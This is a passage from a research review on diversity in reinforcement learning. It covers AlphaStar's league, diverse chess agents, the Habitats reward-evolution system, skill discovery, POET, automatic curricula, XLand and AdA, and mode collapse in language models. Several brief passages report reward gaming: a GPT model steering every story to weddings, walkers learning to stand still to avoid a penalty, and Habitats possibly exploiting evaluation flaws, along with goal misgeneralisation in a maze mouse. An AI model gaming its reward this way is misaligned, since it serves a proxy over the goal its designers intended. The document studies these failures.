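| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
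| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about 84%, although the extra agents also needed more computation. A separate test compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play produced a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 produced by a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

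Much of the league's variety came from human game data. Without any human data, the agent's rating was 149. Starting from a policy that imitated human games raised it to 1,020, and a penalty for straying far from that policy raised it to 1,400. Adding a reward for following strategies sampled from human games brought it to 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

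A league also needs a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy AlphaStar's league. The copy generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, so giving its exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes later work that made exploiters more effective by giving them particular goals.

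### A diverse team of chess players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether variety helps in chess, where such circles are less of a problem. They trained a version of AlphaZero as a team of ten players. All ten shared one neural network, which received the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 earned reward only for results. For the others, the reward was

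λ × (result of the game) + (1 − λ) × (diversity bonus).

The bonus depends on the distance *d* between the average placement of a player's pieces and that of its most similar teammate's. The program multiplies the bonus by 1 − (*d*/ℓ)³, where ℓ is a target distance. At half the target distance this factor is 0.875, so the player earns reward for reaching positions that its teammate rarely reaches. At the target distance the factor is 0, and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond the target distance it is negative, so the player loses reward for reaching such positions, which stops it from playing badly just to be different.

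The players developed different styles. For example, one usually moved its king to safety later than the others, and another preferred to develop a bishop on the edge of the board's long diagonal.

The researchers then gave the team five sets of puzzles that are hard for computers. Each player searched for a move, and a program chose one of these moves without seeing the solution, using the players' own estimates of their chances. The table shows how many more puzzles the team solved than player 0 did alone.

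| Puzzle set | Smaller training run, five players | Full training run, ten players |
|---|---|---|
| STS | +0.86% | +0.39% |
| Challenge | +2.22% | 0% |
| Penrose | +2.94% | −0.61% |
| Hard Talkchess | +11.06% | +9.16% |
| Lichess | +7.34% | +1.67% |

The full version also searched 100 times as many positions per puzzle, and the team's advantage was smaller on every set. The team would have done considerably better if it had always picked a player with the right answer when there was one, so part of the difficulty is recognising the right answer.

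The comparison with player 0 gives the team an advantage, because several players searched each position. But Zahavy and colleagues also let player 0 search repeatedly with different random choices. At every team size and search budget they tried, a team of different players did better than player 0 did with the same number of attempts, which is good evidence that the variety itself helped.

In matches from 74 openings, player 0 was 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained with the same amount of computation. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. The choice was based on the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent, information a player wouldn't normally have.

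Varying the training situations can have a much larger effect than varying the players. When the researchers let an ordinary AlphaZero start its practice games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions, its success rate rose from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set and from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set. However, this approach requires designers to know roughly which situations the agent will face.

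### Habitats

AlphaStar and the chess team both had a fixed idea of success, which was winning. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, a paper from Google DeepMind, removed this as well. Their system evolves the reward functions themselves. Each member of its population is a pair, a reward written as a short computer program and a policy trained to maximise it. Each generation has five steps:

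1. The system trains a new policy from scratch for each new reward. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
2. It scores every policy under every reward.
3. It keeps a pair only if its policy scores highest of all on its own reward, and higher than random actions.
4. A language model called the Planner looks at the scores and at measures of quality and diversity. It decides how many new rewards to create, picks up to three parents for each and writes an instruction, such as to combine two ideas.
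5. A second model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into a program. If the program doesn't run, the Mutator gets three more attempts.

One test environment is a card game with no built-in goal. The agent can draw, discard and arrange cards in three places on a table. Suppose the population has three rewards: one for putting cards in ascending order, one for making a consecutive run such as 3, 4, 5, and one for matching the two outer cards. The scores below are invented.

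| Policy trained for | Ascending order | Consecutive run | Matching outer cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Consecutive run | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Matching outer cards | 5 | 0 | 40 |

A consecutive run is also in ascending order, and the policy trained for runs scores 70 on the ascending-order reward, higher than the policy trained on that reward. The system therefore drops the ascending-order pair and keeps the other two.

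To measure diversity, the system rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 and compares the rows. The first two rows become (0.85, 0.2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which point in similar directions, so the distance between them is 0.15. The third row, (0, 0, 1), is 1 away from both. Behavioural diversity is the average of the three pairwise distances, or 0.72.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. Direct mutation altered the surviving rewards without a Planner, and independent generation wrote new rewards without building on the survivors. The other three environments each simulated a machine: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". The table shows the diversity of the final populations, averaged over three runs.

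| Environment | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The policies also scored about as well on their own rewards as policies from direct mutation. The cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl on its belly and jump on the spot. In one run of the card game, a policy trained on an arithmetic reward replaced several specialists at once, which shrank the population. The Planner then requested new kinds of reward, and variety recovered.

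These diversity scores are hard to compare because each method measures its policies with the rewards it generated. The Planner also receives the diversity score and has instructions to act when it is low, so the search is partly optimizing the score and can raise it without making the policies more diverse.

A test on new tasks gives a fairer comparison. The researchers set aside ten tasks in the card game before evolution began and did not use them during it. They then took 15 finished policies from each method and trained a controller to choose which of the 15 acts at each step. They compared the controller's scores with those of policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. A win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well, and ties count as half a win.

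| Source of the 15 policies | After 5,000 episodes | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.467 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Direct mutation | 0.483 | 0.533 | 0.567 |
| Independent generation | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

With the Habitats policies, the controller did slightly better than policies trained from scratch, using half as many training episodes. Its average score was higher on three tasks, level on five and lower on two. The comparison doesn't show whether the policies trained from scratch needed all 20,000 episodes, so the saving in episodes may be smaller than this suggests.

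It also leaves out the training used for evolution. Training the 15 policies alone took 300,000 episodes. If reusing them saves 10,000 episodes per task, it would take 30 tasks to make up for that training, and more if the discarded policies are included. Total computation also differed between the methods, since the Planner could choose how many new rewards to create.

The results are encouraging but preliminary, since they come from only three runs in four simulated environments. Better language models may improve them. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon in the Planner and Mutator, diversity in the card game rose by 62% with no loss of quality.

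### Whether populations count against the scalar reward

Each policy in these systems still maximises one number. The robot's gaits are scored on speed. AlphaStar's training adds a reward for following human strategies to the reward for winning, and the chess players' training adds a diversity bonus. Habitats has many rewards, but each policy learns from only one. These systems are not evidence against the reward hypothesis. Supporters of the scalar reward have used such methods themselves: Silver and Singh, who both co-wrote "Reward is enough", helped to develop AlphaStar and the chess team respectively.

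A defender of single scalar objectives could also give the whole population one score, as researchers commonly do by adding up the performance of the best solution in each cell. In the two-legged example, replacing the slower limp raises the total from 0.67 to 0.70. But the total depends on which features define the cells, and the designers have to choose those features on grounds other than speed.

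The results are evidence against two habits that often go with a scalar reward. The first is assuming that the best way to get a high score is to train a single policy directly for it. AlphaStar's main agents became better at winning because other agents had different opponents to beat. The second is keeping only the highest-scoring policy. After Cully's robot lost a leg, its objective stayed the same, but a gait from the archive that had been less successful before the damage became the most useful one.

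Training a population helps much less when the score itself is wrong. If a faulty sensor overstates the robot's speed, MAP-Elites will fill each cell with the gait of that kind that gets the highest reading, even if other gaits are faster. People can reject gaits they don't like, but few will inspect all 13,000 in the archive. Habitats makes this kind of review harder because people no longer write the objectives. Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside a simulation it could produce unintended goals and exploit flaws in evaluation, and they want a person to approve any policy before real-world use.

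## Training one agent on many tasks and skills

A single network can also learn many behaviours. Some researchers give it an extra input that selects a skill, much as the chess team's shared network received a player's number. Others train it on so many different tasks that it can't succeed with only a few behaviours.

### Skills that a second network can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a way for an agent to practise before anyone gives it a task. At the start of each episode, a program picks a skill number *z* at random and passes it to the policy, which uses that skill until the episode ends. A second network, called the discriminator, looks at each state the agent reaches and estimates which skill is running. Training maximises

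*H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *S*) + *H*(*A* | *S*, *Z*),

where *Z* is the skill, *S* the state, *A* the action and *H* the entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

- *H*(*Z*) is highest when all skills are equally likely, so the program picks them with equal probability.
- *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known. It is zero if the state always reveals the skill.
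- *H*(*A* | *S*, *Z*) is the randomness of each skill's actions. It pushes skills apart, because two skills that act randomly close to each other would often end up in the same states.

The learning algorithm adds a bonus for randomness. The rest of the objective becomes a reward at each step,

*r* = ln *q*(*z* | *s*) − ln *p*(*z*),

where *q*(*z* | *s*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and *p*(*z*) is the probability of picking that skill.

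Suppose a robot in an empty room has two skills, so *p*(*z*) is 0.5. At first both skills wander everywhere, the discriminator gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. By chance, skill 1 then spends slightly more time on the left. The discriminator learns to give it a probability of 0.6 there and 0.4 on the right, so skill 1 earns 0.18 per step on the left and loses 0.22 on the right. The opposite holds for skill 2. The two move apart until each keeps to its own half, where the discriminator gives it a probability of 1 and every step earns ln 2 = 0.69. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, without the randomness bonus, dividing a simple grid in half is optimal. With the bonus, a shorter border between the halves earns more, because the agent has to act less randomly near the border to avoid crossing it.

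The method needs no task reward, but the agent still maximises a scalar.

A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A controller that chose one of these skills every 10 steps then learned to get the cheetah over hurdles, and another controller guided a four-legged "ant" through five waypoints in order. Conventional algorithms did poorly on both tasks. Starting from the best skill already learned also made learning faster on three standard tasks, although this comparison didn't count the time spent learning the skills.

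### Trivial differences

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills can be easy to distinguish without being usefully different. If a robot stands still with its knee slightly bent in one skill and straight in the other, a good discriminator can tell them apart, and both earn the full reward of 0.69 per step. The randomness bonus was meant to prevent this by blurring small differences.

Later work found that rewarding an agent for learning distinguishable skills wasn't enough. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) explains why such methods may produce only simple, static skills, and instead rewards the agent for travelling far from where it began. But an agent can also cover distance in trivial ways, as *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) points out. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) describes the underlying problem: the original objective encourages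 distinguishable skills but may not encourage the agent to explore the range of possible states.

*METRA* (2023) measures the distance between two states by the time it takes to get from one to the other. A network φ turns each state into a point on a map, and training keeps states that are one step apart within a distance of 1. Each skill *z* is a direction on this map, and the reward for moving from state *s* to *s*′ is (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*. The rewards over an episode add up to the distance travelled in the skill's direction. A robot that can bend its knee in one step therefore earns at most 1 point for it, however often it repeats the movement, while reaching a place 50 steps away can earn up to 50. *METRA* was the first method of this kind to teach simulated four-legged and humanoid robots to move around using only camera images.

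Designers can also narrow the search. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, the skills became more useful for reaching waypoints. This works for the same reason as choosing good features for a MAP-Elites archive, and the designer needs some idea of what the skills will be for.

### POET

Another approach is to vary the problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents obstacle courses for a two-legged walker while learning to solve them. Stanley and Clune were also among its authors. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

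1. It copies courses on which the agent already does well and randomly alters their gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
3. It trains each agent on its own course.
4. It periodically tests the agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

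All the agents had the same scalar reward. They gained points for moving forward, lost a small amount for tilting and for motor effort, and lost 100 points for falling. A score of 230 counted as solving a course.

Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on each of three hard courses that POET had solved. The best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. Lehman and Stanley describe this kind of deception.

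Agents trained on a conventional curriculum, in which the course gradually became more like the target, often solved the easier targets but not the harder ones, even with as much training as POET had used. Moving agents between courses seems to explain much of the difference. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps had to stand up to get over them. When the copy returned to flat ground, it eventually scored 349, against 309 for the original. Without these exchanges, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

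The comparison favours POET because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. It also produces specialist agents, each paired with one course, so it doesn't show how to train a single general agent.

### Choosing levels the agent can learn from

Automatic curriculum methods train one agent on many levels. A "teacher" program chooses the levels, and the agent, or "student", tries to maximise its return on them. The simplest teacher picks levels at random, but most random levels may be either too easy or impossible.

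Many teachers choose levels with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) prefer learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. The table compares the two measures for levels where success earns 1 point.

| Level | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret | Learnability |
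|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Possible but never solved | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, so teachers usually estimate regret, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. In a simulation of robot navigation, Rutherford and colleagues found that two common estimates correlated more with the agent's success rate than with its regret, so the teachers kept choosing levels the agent had already mastered. Their method tries thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability and mixes them with new random ones. It did better than the established methods in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by learnability.

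In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to tens of millions of randomly generated physics puzzles. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the machinery varies so much that the puzzles include walking, grasping and pinball. The agent earned +1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer. They tested it on 74 human-designed levels that it had never trained on. It solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones, but improved only slowly on the large ones. After further training on individual hard levels, it solved some that an agent trained from scratch couldn't. Two established regret-based teachers did no better than random levels in early tests.

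Trying out thousands of levels is practical only in a fast simulator. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) reduces the number of trials by training the teacher partly on synthetic data and giving it a description of what the student can do.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates landscapes and games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on about 700,000 games. A game might reward a player for holding a purple sphere near a yellow one, or for keeping an opponent in sight. The agent received a description of its goal and earned 1 point for every step on which the goal was met and 0 otherwise. A filter selected tasks on which the agent did better than random actions but hadn't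 yet succeeded reliably.

The final agent scored some reward on 95% of 11,746 unseen test tasks, including every one that a person could have solved, though a single successful step was enough to count. On 42 tasks that people had designed, including hide and seek and capture the flag, its average return was 585 out of a possible 900. Some of its success came from trial and error. In one puzzle about arranging three cubes, it moved them around for most of a minute until they happened to be in the right order.

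Its successor, AdA, learns from its own attempts at a new task. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, expanded XLand to more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks by adding rules that the agent may not be able to see. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and be replaced by a new object. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task. It kept its memory between attempts, so it could try combinations of objects and reuse the ones that worked. At test time it learned only through this memory, without changes to its network.

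AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 tasks that people had designed, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

### Many tasks under a scalar reward

XLand, AdA and Kinetix show that agents can be trained on varied tasks with a scalar reward. Each agent received a single number as its reward at each step, and its average return over all the tasks is also a single number. None of the agents needed a vector reward to become more general, so their success doesn't support Vamplew et al.'s case for separate objectives.

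The results from DeepMind's agents don't fully support "Reward is enough", in which Silver and colleagues expected broad abilities to emerge from a single goal, such as collecting pebbles, in a rich enough world. DeepMind's agents became versatile after training on hundreds of thousands of different goals. Habitats, which evolves its own reward functions, also relies on having many goals.

Stooke and colleagues also found a single number inadequate for judging their agents. An agent that scores 1 on eight tasks out of ten and 0 on the other two has a higher average (0.8) than one that scores 0.75 on all ten, despite failing two tasks completely. They therefore compared agents at several percentiles of their scores. In later stages of training, one agent replaced another only if it was better at some percentile and no worse at the rest, so neither agent in the example would replace the other.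 They thus used scalar rewards to train each XLand agent and a form of multi-objective comparison to decide which agents to keep.

### Tasks and scale

The AdA experiments are the best evidence on how much of this generality comes from the tasks and how much from larger networks. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised scores on unseen tasks, especially the ones AdA found hardest. The larger of two networks gained more, which suggests that large networks are more likely to overfit to a limited set of tasks.

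Increasing the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters also raised scores. But the largest network did worse than one with 23 million parameters when it learned from scratch, and overtook it only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a smaller, already trained network. Larger networks also helped less when the tasks were simple.

Choosing the right tasks mattered at least as much as having more of them. AdA did much better with either of two automatic curricula than with randomly chosen tasks. For the earlier XLand agent, removing the task filter reduced the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Variety and scale therefore seem to depend on each other, and these experiments can't show how much each contributes to the agents' generality. Bauer and colleagues based their comparisons on single training runs, though they report that results varied little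 between runs.

Even 10<sup>40</sup> tasks can leave gaps in an agent's skills. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another, because such situations were extremely rare in XLand. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks to an environment from changing the environment's rules, such as which actions are available and what they do. AdA's tasks had hidden rules that varied some of this, but the controls and basic physics were the same in every task.

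### Agents that generate their own tasks

Recent systems use language models to create more varied environments. *Agent-World* (2026) starts from thousands of real-world themes and searches the web for databases and software tools related to each. It then generates tasks whose results a program can check and uses those checks as rewards. When tests reveal a weakness, it creates more environments and tasks that target it. OMNI-EPIC, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, writes the code for new environments and asks a model which tasks are new and learnable.

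SIMA 2, a 2025 agent built on Google's Gemini, also generates its own tasks and rewards. According to *SPADE* (2026), it learned new skills in unfamiliar 3D worlds, including worlds generated by another model. Because SIMA 2 started from Gemini, its breadth is weaker evidence for the benefits of task variety than that of AdA, which learned without any human text.

When tasks are generated automatically, people don't have to write thousands of them, but no person checks most of the rewards. The ACES puzzle generator filled its archive with mislabelled puzzles because one model relied on comments written by another. A program that runs the code and checks the result is harder to fool, but it can still check the wrong thing.

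### Whether varied levels teach the right goal

The main tests of Kinetix and AdA measured success, not safety. Stooke and colleagues did examine how their agents treated other players. When an agent could choose between two equally useful spheres, later versions increasingly left the other player the one it wanted, although this didn't increase their own return on average. In a version of the game of chicken, agents became more cooperative towards copies of themselves but tried to dominate less-trained versions. These observations of social behaviour don't show whether an agent has learned the goal its designers intended.

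Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this directly. A simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. But the mouse's regret on those rare levels is close to 1, so a teacher that looks for high regret will choose them again and again. The aim is to find

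min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>level</sub> (best possible return − return of π),

the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to this ideal must also do nearly as well as possible on the true goal, whatever mix of levels it meets later. Ordinary training on a fixed mix has no such guarantee.

In experiments with three environments, agents trained on random levels learned the intended goal in two of them only when about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the wrong goal, for example by placing the cheese away from the corner. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. With regret-based teachers, 1% was enough in the cheese maze. The most advanced teacher, which could edit levels and was given the exact regret, worked well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

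Exact regret is rarely available outside such small worlds. In a harder environment with keys and chests, the same teacher, using estimated regret, did worse than random level selection. The method also assumes that designers can create informative levels and that the reward is correct on them, so it addresses goal misgeneralisation but not a faulty proxy reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether learnability-based teachers prevent the same failure. Such teachers might not, because a mouse that always ignores cheese outside the corner has a success rate near zero on the levels that could correct it. Those levels have high regret but almost no learnability, so a learnability-based teacher would tend to skip them.

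## Loss of variety in language models and methods that restore it

A language model learns from text by many people, so at first it can answer most requests in many ways. Later training makes the model more useful but often makes its answers more alike. One cause is training on a single reward, which can reduce variety even when the reward is accurate.

### Why one score favours one kind of answer

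Suppose a developer wants cheerful stories. The original model writes about a holiday 50% of the time, a new job 30% of the time and a wedding 20% of the time. A reward model scores these stories 0.9, 0.8 and 1 respectively, so the average score is 0.89. Replacing any other story with a wedding raises the average, so the model scores highest by writing only about weddings. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this loss of variety distribution collapse and argue that it is unavoidable when training maximises the reward alone.

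Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π<sub>0</sub>),

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the best policy gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

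π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × e<sup>*R*(*y*)/β</sup>,

where *R*(*y*) is the answer's reward. The table applies this to the three stories.

| Story | Score | Original model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 1.0 | 20% | 24.7% | 47.1% | over 99.9% |
| Holiday | 0.9 | 50% | 50.5% | 43.3% | under 0.1% |
| New job | 0.8 | 30% | 24.8% | 9.6% | under 0.1% |

A strong penalty preserves variety but also keeps the lowest-scoring stories, while a weak one barely preserves variety. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight (β) of 0.001 as common. At that weight, if two answers start out equally probable, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other.

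On mathematics problems, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The formula then keeps correct answers in their original proportions, whatever the value of β, so a rare but valid method stays rare. Actual training can reduce variety further. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write either 1 or 2, with full reward for both, the model ended up writing only one of the two numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs.

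Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this loss of variety. In their simplified model, training pushes each answer by its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and the model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30% of the time, and wrong answers the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The more common answer therefore increases its lead, even though both earn the same reward. The lead grows more slowly as wrong answers become rarer, because the advantages of the correct answers shrink towards zero.

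### The wedding parties

Dharna and colleagues describe an extreme case of lost variety at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model that scored how positive a text was. The model steered the story to a wedding party whatever opening the researchers gave it. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

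Christiano suggested that the reward model was poor at rating sentiment, and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The case is therefore partly specification gaming. But a more accurate reward model might not have prevented the loss of variety, since maximising the score would still favour whichever happy event scored slightly above the rest.

### When models lose variety

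The wedding story became widely known through a 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which also described strangely uniform answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The post originally attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its author later learned that OpenAI hadn't trained that model this way. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, couldn't reproduce the results in text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. In some cases, feedback-trained models gave more varied outputs than base models, which have learned only to predict text.

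Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating reference summaries and then by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The second stage improved its summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it hadn't trained on. In a separate instruction-following test, reinforcement learning helped most with the least familiar instructions.

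But feedback training reduced variety. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post, the feedback-trained model's summaries differed much less in wording and meaning than the earlier model's, though a measure of logical contradictions showed no real difference. Strengthening the penalty for departing from the earlier model made the summaries worse and even less varied. The formula for the best policy suggests the opposite, so training evidently doesn't always end near that policy.

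*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every training stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, learned first by imitating example answers, then from pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning. A third version learned only by reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

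| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the Think model came from imitation, before it received any reward. Its examples came from only two other models, which probably explains much of the narrowing. The Instruct model started from Think's imitation stage and recovered some variety by learning from a wider range of sources. So the scalar reward wasn't the main cause in these models, although it mattered on some tasks. On school mathematics problems, the final stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety.

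Some of the lost variety was also worthless, because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, they estimated that 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

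### One attempt or many

A model with less variety can be more accurate on its first attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 5% of the problems on the first attempt (pass@1), but 1 − 0.95<sup>128</sup> = 99.9% of them at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Another model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@128 are both 60%.

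*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, coding and problems with images. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

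Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without teaching new ones.

That conclusion applies to the training methods of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and longer interactions with an environment might change it. Reinforcement learning can produce new strategies in other settings, as AlphaZero showed. AI has also since solved open problems, which makes a fixed ceiling less plausible, although the models that solved them had much stronger starting points. The results are better evidence of a trade-off between getting one answer right and finding a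 right answer over many attempts. Extra attempts are most valuable when a program can recognise the right answer, as in coding. A user who sees only one answer is usually better off with the trained model.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Using several models doesn't necessarily restore variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each from every model. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help.

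Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with clearly different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than first appeared.

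The main example, a request for a metaphor about time, was also unusually favourable to the claim because it drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. In their sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have used that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither team measured how often people choose it today. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than those of the people whose writing they learned from.

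### Changing the reward

The oldest remedy for lost variety is a bonus for randomness. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), such bonuses can make training unstable, and penalties for moving away from an earlier model can limit how far the reward improves. Newer methods are designed to reward useful variety more precisely.

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards an answer by multiplying its quality score by a score for how much its meaning differs from that of other answers to the same prompt. With invented scores, a good but familiar answer might get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a slightly worse but original one 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Nonsense with a quality of 0 receives no reward, however original it is. Diverse Preference Optimization instead changes how training pairs are chosen.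 The preferred answer in a pair is the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

Both depend on a measure of difference, which is another proxy. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that such methods variously use an answer's probability, its distance in meaning from other answers, or its overlap with them in wording. As the Think version of Olmo 3 learned to write stories, its variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, which a reward for new wording would have counted as an improvement, but its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another.

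**Rewarding the best of several attempts.** Training can also give a group of answers a single reward for its best member. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which it needs. If the reward is for a single attempt, the best policy always uses the first method and succeeds 60% of the time. If the reward is for at least one success in two attempts, the best policy uses the first method with probability 0.6. It then succeeds on

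0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 76%

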